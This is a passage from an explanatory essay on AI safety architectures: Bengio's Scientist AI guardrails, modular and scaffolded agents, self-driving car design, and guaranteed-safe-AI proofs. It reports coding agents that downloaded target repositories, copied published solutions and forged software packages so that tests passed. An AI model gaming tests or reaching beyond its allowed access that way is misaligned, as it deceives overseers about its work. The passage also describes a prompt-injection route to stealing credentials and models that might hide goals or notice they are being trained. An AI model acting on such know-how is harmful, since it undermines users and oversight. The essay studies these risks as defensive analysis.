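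Scientist AI changes the data by adding labels. Proven theorems, program outputs and direct measurements are labelled as facts. Nearly everything else is labelled as a "communication act", a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. For instance, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. To explain such a record, the network has to assign a probability to the claim itself, written in the format for facts. Users later ask questions in the same format to get the network's estimate of what is true rather than its guess at what a person would say.

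The main network, called the Predictor, gives the probability that a statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, can generate other relevant statements, a little like the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each of these a probability too, and the system averages over several such explanations.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this design can retain everything a language model can do, because predicting the next word is equivalent to assigning a probability to each statement of the form "the next word is X", and the labels add information without removing any. They had not tested whether current training methods achieve this. A network trained this way might need much more computation to learn what a language model knows, even if it could in principle represent all of it.

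Bengio expects better performance, because the system would reason in explicit steps and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing heavily in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that the companies were absorbed in short-term competition and did not really understand his work, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics.

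More surprisingly, Bengio now wants to build agents on the Predictor. A program could use it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, then choose actions based on both estimates. He would use one network for both estimates, because a separately trained agent might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that searches through a million harmful actions will find about a hundred that get past it. Training the agent and guardrail together would let developers steer the agent away from actions whose harm estimates are unreliable.

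This largely concedes Gwern's point about use. It also leaves the most marketable version without a published safety case. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the formal argument does not by itself cover more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio says he is developing similar mathematics that will work for them.

Bengio does not expect training to cost significantly more than it does now. A company that used a Scientist AI only to monitor its existing agent would have to train two models, which could roughly double the computation. He thinks a guardrail could need less computation because it specialises in predicting harm, although the 2025 proposal required it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

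### Whether selection for accuracy brings goals back

An AI selected for accurate predictions could gain an incentive to make the world more predictable. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. An AI that people trusted enough could do something similar by predicting the winner of an election, since a prediction for either candidate might come true once people had heard it.

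Bengio's main safeguard is a rule called consequence invariance. Training may reward a network for how well it explains a fixed set of past data, but never for anything that happens because of its answers. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer when asked. For self-fulfilling predictions, it must estimate what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, and a separate, auditable program chooses among the answers that would come true.

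The rule also forbids developers from keeping whichever version makes the fewest errors after release, because that would select for versions that influence the world. Companies would find this hard to accept, since they normally measure how their products perform in use and keep the better ones.

A network might also develop goals during training without anyone rewarding them. The 2025 proposal relies partly on the prior to prevent this. A theory that contains a hidden agenda takes longer to write down, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely under the prior. But any good theory of the world must already describe people who scheme, so referring to one of them might not take many extra bits. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

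The 2026 paper takes a different approach and limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the correct posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

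They expect R to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could cause severe psychological harm to 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them, making 10,000 mistakes in all. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and a hidden goal in a network would break that independence by causing all the mistakes together. If one network in a million had such a goal, R would be about one in a million however many mistakes the harm required.

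C is just as uncertain. Training never rewards harm, but it rewards skill at prediction, which may include learning to plan. Bengio and colleagues assume that any such side effect is limited. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that a search for dangerous Predictors could show that R is too large but not that it is small enough.

### What the Bayesian part adds

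A sceptic could accept the aim of building an honest predictor but doubt that the Bayesian part contributes much. Nobody can compute the true posterior over theories of the whole world, so users would trust a large network's output because it had done well in tests, as they do now. Bengio says the new training "isn't so different" from the ordinary method of maximising the probability of the observed data. Developers also have simpler ways to reduce overconfidence, such as training several networks and comparing their answers.

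The best reply is that the training objective determines what a network gets closer to as it improves. An imitator gets closer to what people would say, while the Predictor should get closer to what the evidence supports, and these differ whenever most people are wrong. This is an advantage if the system works, but much of it may come from labeling the data, which developers could also try with ordinary training.

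The labels may work better in some subjects than in others. The recorded facts come mostly from mathematics, programs and science, while a guardrail often requires knowledge about people. Wiblin could imagine the training carrying over to psychology or failing completely there. Bengio expects that a failure would show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1, and that a guardrail would then probably reject the request.

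The network could also fail while still giving confident answers. In politics, for example, it might learn that the format for facts means "what well-informed people would agree on", which explains most of the records almost as well as the truth does. Bengio and colleagues treat the intended meaning as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations. They also accept that the network might have beliefs it cannot put into words, which nobody could find by asking.

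### What LawZero has tested

Late in November 2026, LawZero's research page listed only one experiment, and it did not test Scientist AI training. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to notice that it is being trained, which would matter for safety tests. The result is not evidence that a Scientist AI would be honest or capable. There appears to be no published test of Scientist AI training at frontier scale.

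Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans two kinds of test. It would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune larger existing models and check whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to systems trained from scratch.

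Any loss of capability is already proving difficult to measure. LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tried do worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had overfitted them to those benchmarks. A drop in a fine-tuned model's score may therefore have nothing to do with the Scientist AI objective. The models trained from scratch should allow a fairer comparison, provided that LawZero compares them at several sizes.

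## Modular agent architectures: structure inside one agent

The overseer of a modular agent would look at what its parts exchange, such as a plan or a predicted outcome, and could step in before the agent acts, without having to understand the networks inside those parts. Drexler's services also divide up work, but among separate systems rather than parts of one agent.

Designers disagree about how much of the agent people should specify. Conjecture, a London startup, wanted the reasoning itself to follow readable steps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would specify little more than the agent's layout and basic objective. Many agents in use in late 2026 consist of one large language model inside a scaffold, which is hand-written code that divides tasks, calls tools and passes results between steps.

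### Cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation*, which Conjecture announced in February 2023, proposes AI that would play chess well for the same reasons a person does. Engineers would copy the steps of human reasoning, not the neurons that carry them out. Conjecture calls any computation that nobody understands "Magic". It accepts that a useful system will need some, but wants as little as possible and a record of where it is. This follows the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to mark any code that might use memory unsafely so that reviewers know where to look.

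Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a system whose learned parts are language models trained for specific, predictable tasks. Developers connect the models with explicit workflows that users can read and edit. In a contract review, for example, one model might find the payment clauses, another might compare them with company policy, and the workflow would send any conflict to a lawyer. The lawyer could read each intermediate result and reorder the steps, but could not see how the first model recognised a clause.

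Conjecture hopes that this much understanding would let developers keep a system at roughly human ability, where existing laws and institutions work tolerably well. One commenter doubted that they work that well, since people can't reliably build a corporation whose leaders behave safely. Limiting each model also doesn't necessarily limit the system, because modest components can combine into a much more capable whole.

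Conjecture does not dispute Sutton's history. It concedes that its path to general AI is slower, and likens its approach to Deep Blue and the mainstream one to AlphaZero. It also withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders could not measure how much the restrictions reduced capability.

### LeCun's world model, cost and planner

LeCun (2022) proposed an agent with six modules in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts the result of an action, and the cost module scores that result. An actor proposes actions, a memory stores states, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, each module is differentiable. A program can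 therefore calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output, and pass that information back to earlier modules.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions and the world model predicts the resulting states. The cost module then gives each state a number, which lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe as the agent's level of discomfort. Suppose braking leads to costs of 2 and then 1, while swerving leads to 1 and then 6. The totals are 3 and 7, so the agent brakes, looks again and makes a new plan.

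Nearly everything in this design is learned. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* says the exceptions are the actor and the "intrinsic cost", a part of the cost module that never changes. A LessWrong discussion of LeCun's paper, *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, counts the actor as trainable too. Both are partly right, because the actor can either search for a good plan or use a fast policy trained to imitate such plans. A second part of the cost module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

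In principle, an overseer could see what the agent expects to happen, and how it scores that outcome, before the agent acts. But LeCun's world model makes its predictions in a learned representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. The overseer would get a list of numbers and need another tool to turn it into a picture or a sentence.

A more basic objection in the LessWrong discussion is that this agent is an optimiser by design, so a badly chosen cost could be catastrophic. If the cost is human pain, for example, the agent might keep everyone sedated. Making the intrinsic cost unchangeable stops the agent from altering its objective, but does not help if people chose the wrong one.

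Sutton's complaint about hand-written knowledge hardly applies to LeCun's design, which closely resembles Sutton's own four-part agent. Its division into modules is more vulnerable, because the modules are differentiable and developers could train them together. Joint training might push the world model towards predictions that score well on the agent's cost function instead of accurate ones. The module would still be labelled "world model", but inspecting it would no longer be a reliable way to learn what the agent expects to happen.

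### Learned perception with classical planning

A contributor to an online debate about reinforcement learning suggested that developers could train an agent, discard the part that chooses actions, and keep only its perception and world model. Well-understood planning algorithms, such as tree search, would then choose the actions. Developers could also use the world model to screen other agents, by simulating what a suspicious agent would do and checking whether many people die in the simulation.

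The reply was that nobody would know what the world model's concepts were. It might contain ten million numbered nodes and a billion connections, such as one from node 1984357 to node 9238572, meaning that the first implies the second with strength 0.16209. This might represent the fact that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but the model would have no labels to show that. A plan would be a list of several thousand such numbers, and a reader could not tell whether carrying it out would kill anyone.

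The model would also keep changing. By the reply's estimate, a person consults and revises their picture of the world about five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. An inspector who spent one minute on each revision would need 300 hours to check an hour's work.

This seems right for an agent that has to understand the whole world. The problem is more manageable for a narrow task, because developers can train a network to output a few named quantities, such as the position and speed of every nearby car. The planner uses only those quantities, so it can't use anything else the network detects that people haven't named.

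### Language models inside scaffolds

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The scaffold sends the model the request, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that runs the test. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. If the conversation gets too long for the model, the scaffold drops old output or asks for a summary.

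Scaffolds also restrict what the agent can do. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that rejects any file path outside the project and prevents the agent from changing a file it has not read. It also sorts actions into those that are allowed, blocked or need approval first.

| Design | What is learned | What people write or fix | What an overseer can inspect |
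|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | Models for specific tasks | The workflow that connects them | The workflow and every intermediate result |
| LeCun's architecture | Perception, world model, critic and part of the actor | The layout and the intrinsic cost | Predicted outcomes and their costs, after translation |
| Language model in a scaffold | Nearly all the reasoning, in one general model | Tools, instructions, permissions and the log | Commands, file changes and messages between agents |

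The scaffold leaves the most to learning, and it is the only one of the three designs in very wide use.

### Scaffold code that developers delete

Developers who work with scaffolds every day often agree with Sutton. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by engineers at Anthropic, says that scaffolds encode assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions go stale. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, so the engineers made the scaffold periodically clear the conversation and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this habit, so the resets "had become dead weight".

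A more ambitious scaffold from Anthropic used three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator wrote the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the result like a user and sent back anything below standard. When asked to build a tool for making retro video games, the three agents cost more than 20 times as much as Opus 4.5 working alone, but their game was playable. The characters in the lone agent's game did not respond to the controls.

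When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer who had built this scaffold dropped the rule about working on one feature at a time and had the evaluator check the program only at the end. The engineer kept the planner because the generator attempted too little without it. The evaluator still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability, but it had become an unnecessary expense for easier ones.

In Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny says that no part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, existed six months earlier. He describes constantly choosing between engineering work that might add 10 or 20 percent and waiting for the next model. His team keeps a framed copy of *The Bitter Lesson* on the wall, according to *All insights*, a set of notes on the same interview.

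Anthropic later deleted 80 percent of the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model, as reported in The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*. Cherny explained that many of them corrected mistakes that Claude Opus 5 no longer makes. His team deletes all the instructions, sees where the model fails, and puts back only the lines that fix those failures. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Cherny also describes workflows in which Claude divides the work among its own subagents and directs them, a job that an engineer's script used to do.

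Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in telling customers to wait for the next one. Its evidence is also mostly anecdotal, which makes it weaker than controlled tests. The comparison of game makers, for instance, rests on one run of each kind.

### The same model under different scaffolds

Scaffolds used to make a large difference to programming agents. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent, depending on the scaffold. The best scaffold also depended on the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models with SeeAct.

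The differences are usually smaller for recent models. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, compared commercial scaffolds with the ones it uses in its own research. It measured the task length, in time a skilled person would need, at which an agent's success rate fell to half. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent.

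An agent's results vary from run to run, so a gap between two scaffolds may be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, under three scaffolds, and also ran the same scaffold twice to check for this. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode are full commercial-style products with many tools. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed 13 percent of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while changing the model changed 26 percent.

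*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three more models on 642 longer tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent, and task difficulty 32 percent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each experiment.

| Model | Tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Third scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 (Claude Code) |
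| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, average of two runs | 445 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 83.4 (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 (Claude Code) |
| Kimi K3 | 642 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 96.0 (Pi) |
| GLM-5.3 | 642 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 (Pi) |
| Inkling | 642 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 84.1 (Pi) |

Qwen's low score under OpenCode is probably due to how OpenCode handled replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed.

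Costs varied much more than scores across scaffolds. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task under Claude Code and 1.36 under OpenCode, with no detectable gain in score. With Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8 percent more per attempt than the cheapest. The simplest scaffold sends less text at each step, but some models take more steps with it, so it was not always the cheapest. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task across three scaffolds, with success rates within 8 points of each other. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model used 139 times as many tokens under one scaffold as under another to finish the same job.

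More engineering does not reliably help either. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on 50 tasks with each of 35 successive releases of a scaffold called Qwen Code. With the later releases, the model solved no more tasks, within the margin of error, but used nearly twice as many tokens.

Fan and colleagues show that a component's value depends on the model. They had a scaffold maintain a written plan and remind the model of it at every step. The plan raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved by the 30-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-3 from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. The 550-billion-parameter version did slightly worse with the plan, solving 65.8 percent instead of 67.8, though it cost 30 percent less. As the bitter lesson predicts, structure that helped the weaker model did not raise the stronger model's success rate.

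However, some evidence suggests that scaffolds still help strong models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher with scaffolds that separated planning from action than with a simple loop. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Claude model gained the most. The simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, though, and the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the scaffold may have supplied planning that they would normally do themselves. The 28-point gap also excludes runs that hit a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points.

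*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) also reports large scaffold effects in results from a public leaderboard. For a given model, the typical gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points, more than the 12 points between the best and worst models under a given scaffold. But different teams submitted these results at different times, and three submissions of the same model and nominally the same scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks.

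On balance, the critics are right that elaborate scaffolds do little to raise strong models' success rate at programming. This weakens the case for oversight less than it may seem to, because a developer who wants an elaborate scaffold for inspection gives up little except money if it solves about as many tasks as a simple one. The evidence is limited because several models solved nearly every task, leaving little room for a difference to appear. These scaffolds also leave the model's reasoning whole, so the results don't show how much performance would be lost by breaking that reasoning into steps, as Conjecture wanted.

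### Self-driving cars

Driving is a better test of structure for safety, because mistakes can kill people. In a conventional self-driving car, one module finds other road users, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. Engineers can examine each module's output. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the history of her movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The modular design helped investigators trace the failure, but the failure also lay in what one module passed to the next.

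Peter McCluskey proposed counting the independently trained modules in a car's software to test whether Drexler was right. By that measure, the evidence has mostly favoured the bitter lesson. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, widely released in early 2024, describe a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also relies heavily on learning but keeps more structure. In December 2025 it described a large model that developers can train as a whole but that still outputs recognisable objects and road features.

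In a 2025 study for Waymo, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. Late that year, Tesla reported about one major collision per 5 million miles with Full Self-Driving switched on, compared with one per 700,000 miles for US drivers in general. The two companies' figures are not comparable because they count different kinds of crash on different roads, and because a person supervises the Tesla and takes over when it makes a mistake, so Tesla's figure measures the software and the driver together.

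Intervention rates come closer to measuring the software alone. AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates cars, drove a Tesla for 1,000 miles in 2024 and had to intervene about once every 13 miles. Waymo reported about one disengagement per 17,000 miles for its test cars in California in 2023. AMCI and Waymo used different standards for when to step in, and Tesla has updated its software since. Waymo also uses detailed maps, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from modularity, but they do show that a company can keep some inspectable structure without falling behind on safety.

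The more interesting structure is outside the learned driver. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks the paths the model proposes. Nvidia's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, announced in January 2026, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. Both resemble the guaranteed safe AI design in which a simple check can overrule an opaque controller, though a check in a car need not come with a formal proof. Measuring what the check adds would require comparing the same learned driver with and without it, and overall crash rates don't provide that comparison.

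### Competence and permission

Most of the code that Anthropic deleted had made up for things the model did badly, so a better model needed less of it. Code that keeps a password away from the model instead restricts what the model can access, and developers have no reason to remove it when the model improves.

Anthropic's managed agents, for example, keep the user's credentials away from the code that Claude writes. In an early version, both were in the same container, so an attacker who hid instructions in a document only had to get Claude to search its own container for the credentials. The engineers could have limited what each credential allowed, but they thought this still relied on a guess about what Claude could not do with a limited one. Instead, they moved the credentials to a vault. When Claude needs an outside service, it sends the request to a separate program, which fetches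 the credential and makes the call. The engineers also store the log of events outside the scaffold, so it survives a scaffold crash. They expect to keep replacing scaffolds but want these boundaries to last.

Coding tests show why such limits still matter for strong models. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 it downloaded the project it was supposed to be fixing. In earlier runs, a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those with the site blocked. The researchers then cut off all network access except the connection to the model. Some agents forged software packages they could not download. With these forgeries, the tests passed in the agent's own workspace but failed when the researchers applied the agent's recorded changes to a clean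 copy.

Developers may also find permissions easier to maintain than the rest of the scaffold. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to security components rarely harmed an agent's performance, while changes to how the scaffold managed the conversation often did.

The two kinds of structure are not always separate, however, so deleting code that no longer adds competence can also remove a point of inspection. Fan and colleagues compared a set of specialised tools with a bare command line. With the command line, the largest Nemotron model solved 69.4 percent of SWE-bench tasks instead of 65.8 percent, at less than half the cost, while Mistral-Medium-3.5 fell from 68.6 to 45.4 percent. A developer using that Nemotron model would have good reason to drop the tools. But the tools also recorded which files the agent had read and blocked changes to the others, and a reviewer can judge a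 request to edit one file more easily than a long command that does several things at once.

Anthropic's evaluator has the same weakness. It began as a check on quality and became unnecessary on tasks the model could do reliably alone. A company that justifies a safety check by better products will probably drop it once it no longer improves them, unless somebody also requires it for safety.

Cognitive emulation is the most vulnerable of the three designs to this objection, because its competence has to come largely from the same readable workflow that makes it inspectable. LeCun's split between world model and planner will last only if it performs well. His intrinsic cost is different from both a source of competence and a limit on what the agent may touch, because it determines what the agent pursues, which people will still have to choose however well the agent learns. In self-driving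 cars, joint training has removed much of the boundary between perception and planning, but the separate check on the chosen path has survived.

Logs can last as well, but they become harder to use as agents do more. The AI Corner reports that one of Cherny's agents had been running for over two weeks, and a run that long could produce far more text than a person would read. When an agent directs its own subagents, no engineer has decided in advance what their messages should contain. An overseer will need another model to read the log, and that model may have the same blind spots as the agent.

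## Whether an explicit world model must match the AI it checks

A readable world model would let an overseer check an agent without sharing the agent's blind spots, but only if people can build the model without first matching what the agent knows. If the model has to predict the world about as well as the AI does, guaranteed safe AI needs a second system that is as capable as the leading learned one and also readable. Sutton's history is strong evidence that no one will manage to build such a system. The history matters much less if a far cruder model is enough.

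### Greenblatt and Skalse

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in 2024 with Joar Skalse, co-lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Greenblatt thought a readable model as smart as the AI would be unworkable, even if other AI systems did most of the labour. He also thought making the model cautious would not help much, because even a cautious model has to predict well before it can be used to approve anything useful.

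Greenblatt relied on an example from Fabien Roger, another safety researcher. Suppose people want only a screen that reliably shows which Python program is running on their computer. The AI proposes running code that might make the screen show something false by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw the software's developers don't know about. Roger asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day, or whether people would have to verify all the computer's software and hardware. If the model can't distinguish an exploit from ordinary code, the only safe policy is to run no code. Greenblatt concluded that distinguishing them probably takes "nearly as much intelligence as our AI has".

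One reply to Roger was that training could penalise the AI for any action that could not be shown to be safe using the model. The AI would then learn to write simple code that is easy to prove safe, which would shift part of the work from the model to the AI. It is also easier to show that one piece of code does not affect the screen than to show that the whole computer has no flaws. Roger accepted this, but he doubted that any formal method on the horizon could do even that much while staying competitive. He considered computers the easy case, and had no idea how to begin proving that a sentence would not persuade people of something in a way they would have objected to beforehand.

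Skalse replied that the world model has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. A programmer can prove that a program will finish within a certain time and memory without modelling where its inputs come from. An engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the Earth's climate. Skalse thought some specifications for AI would be similar, such as a rule that it never copies itself to an outside computer or never tampers with a certain sensor.

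Greenblatt doubted that leaving variables out makes the remaining ones easier to predict, because almost anything can affect them. He compared leaving variables out to asking for a readable program that predicts text as well as the AI does, but only in scientific papers and only in lower case. The program would have less to predict but would need much the same knowledge.

Each of them seems right about his own examples. The bridge engineer can ignore nearly everything because it affects the bridge only through a few quantities, such as how hard the ground shakes. The proof covers any earthquake up to the limit, whatever caused it. Whether a hospital patient survives is also a single variable, but it may depend on the chemistry of a drug, a fault in a pump or a doctor's misunderstanding. Nobody can list a few quantities that capture how all of these causes affect the patient.

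Greenblatt then asked for a harder example, since people can already verify bridges and protocols with conventional tools. He wanted a case where people can't check an AI's output today but could with a new world model that is not itself very smart. He thought that even a perfectly readable model as smart as GPT-3 would be no use for this. Skalse agreed about GPT-3, whose abilities he called "wide but shallow", and said that safety proofs mostly need abilities that are narrow but deep. He proposed a detailed computational model of the human body, which could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. People could use this model to check drugs designed by an AI, even if the AI knew many things that the model leaves out.

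This is the right kind of answer, but nobody had such a model in 2024. Skalse expected AI to help build it. If the useful part of the model turned out to be a trained network, people would have to decide how far to trust another system they couldn't interpret.

### The open agency plan

Greenblatt had in mind an older and more ambitious plan. Dalrymple described it in 2022 as the open agency architecture and expected it to take five to ten years. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explains the plan in more detail, and Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", proofread it.

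In the plan, language models close to human-level general ability use scientific knowledge to write the world model, a formal description of the world at many scales, and people check it line by line. The model includes fine detail only where it matters. For a robot in a room, it needs the laws of chemistry if the robot is running a chemistry experiment, but usually not otherwise. Other language models help people state which outcomes are unacceptable. Developers then train an AI inside the world model, try to prove that its strategy avoids those outcomes, and use the strategy in the real world for a limited time.

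Dalrymple hoped that crude specifications would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels because, like the bridge engineer, they need to control only one quantity.

Kolly and Segerie compare the world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and one about space flight. Dalrymple thought building it would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's account found this very implausible, and doubted that the method could prove a robot factory safe, which seemed like a minimum for making AI useful. In another review, one of the pair complained that after two years nobody had built even a toy version, such as a world model for a Super Mario game.

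The plan avoids part of Sutton's objection because AI writes the model. Checking the model line by line is a bigger problem. If it had 100 million lines and a scientist could check 100 lines a day, the checking would take a million working days, or about 4,000 years of one person's work. Four thousand scientists could do it in a year, which is possible for a project this important, but they would have to redo much of it if the next generation of AI required a model ten times as detailed. Some researchers hope to remove this labour by automatically translating what a large network has learned into readable code. So far, researchers have extracted whole programs only from very small networks.

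### Proving limits instead of predicting the future

In 2026 Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the world model is meant to support proofs of statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1 percent". Dalrymple said people often misunderstand this purpose. The model is "not a simulator", and nobody should expect it to predict the weather 15 years ahead. A proof about hurricanes might need only a limit on the energy available to storms, rather than the detailed measurements of today's atmosphere that a forecast requires.

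Kolly and Segerie had described a "detailed world simulation" in which developers would train the AI, so Dalrymple seems to have changed his emphasis as well as corrected a misunderstanding. The change helps his case, because a proof of a limit can leave open most of the details that a simulator has to get right.

He also argues that the model can be far simpler than the AI's work. The best scientific theories are short, while the best engineering designs, such as a graphics processor with billions of components, are extremely complicated. He expects a superintelligent AI's solutions to large problems, and its proofs that those solutions are safe, to be too complicated for anyone to follow. But the proofs would rest on assumptions that the scientific community could just about understand, after thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists had audited them with AI's help.

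This is probably the best answer to Greenblatt, because people would have to understand the assumptions but not the AI's solution. It works only if someone can find the proof with a practical amount of resources.

The answer works less well where the important facts can't be stated briefly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. There are many such facts, and scientists don't know all of them. Dalrymple's list of early uses, which includes power grids, supply chains, aerospace and the manufacture of medicines, mostly avoids this problem. When he gave the interview, the programme had produced mostly theory, and he expected the first useful tools at the end of 2027.

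### Joining proofs about parts

Even a power grid is too large to prove safe all at once. Dalrymple would split such proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system has a contract stating how it will behave if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Engineers prove each contract separately, then check that every assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from the world model.

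Suppose an AI schedules the work in a data centre, and the specification requires the cooling water to stay at or below 20 °C. The world model assumes that the air outside never gets hotter than 45 °C. Engineers prove two contracts:

- Computers: if the water is at or below 20 °C when a minute begins, they give off at most 9 megawatts of heat during that minute.
- Cooling plant: if the water starts the minute at or below 20 °C, the outside air is at most 45 °C and the heat is at most 10 megawatts, the water stays at or below 20 °C until the next minute begins.

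The argument works if the water is cool enough at the start, even though each contract relies on the other. The computers then stay below 9 megawatts for the first minute, which lets the cooling plant keep the water cool, so both contracts apply again in the second minute. This continues as long as the outside air stays within its limit.

The proof about the cooling plant doesn't depend on which programs are running. If the hardware enforces the 9-megawatt limit, the company can replace the scheduler with a network a thousand times larger and keep both proofs. For a component with no clear specification of its own, such as a network that recognises cyclists, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes techniques that automatically infer its contract from the specification for the whole system.

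The contracts can still miss a way for the AI to cause harm. If the scheduler can send email, it might persuade a technician to turn off a pump, and neither contract mentions technicians. The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system therefore requires the world model to cover every potential effect relevant to the specification. Engineers can plausibly meet this requirement for a scheduler that can output only a list of jobs. But they would need to predict how people respond to a very persuasive correspondent if the agent could write to anyone, and Greenblatt's objection applies in that case.

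### Dickson's objections from the physical world

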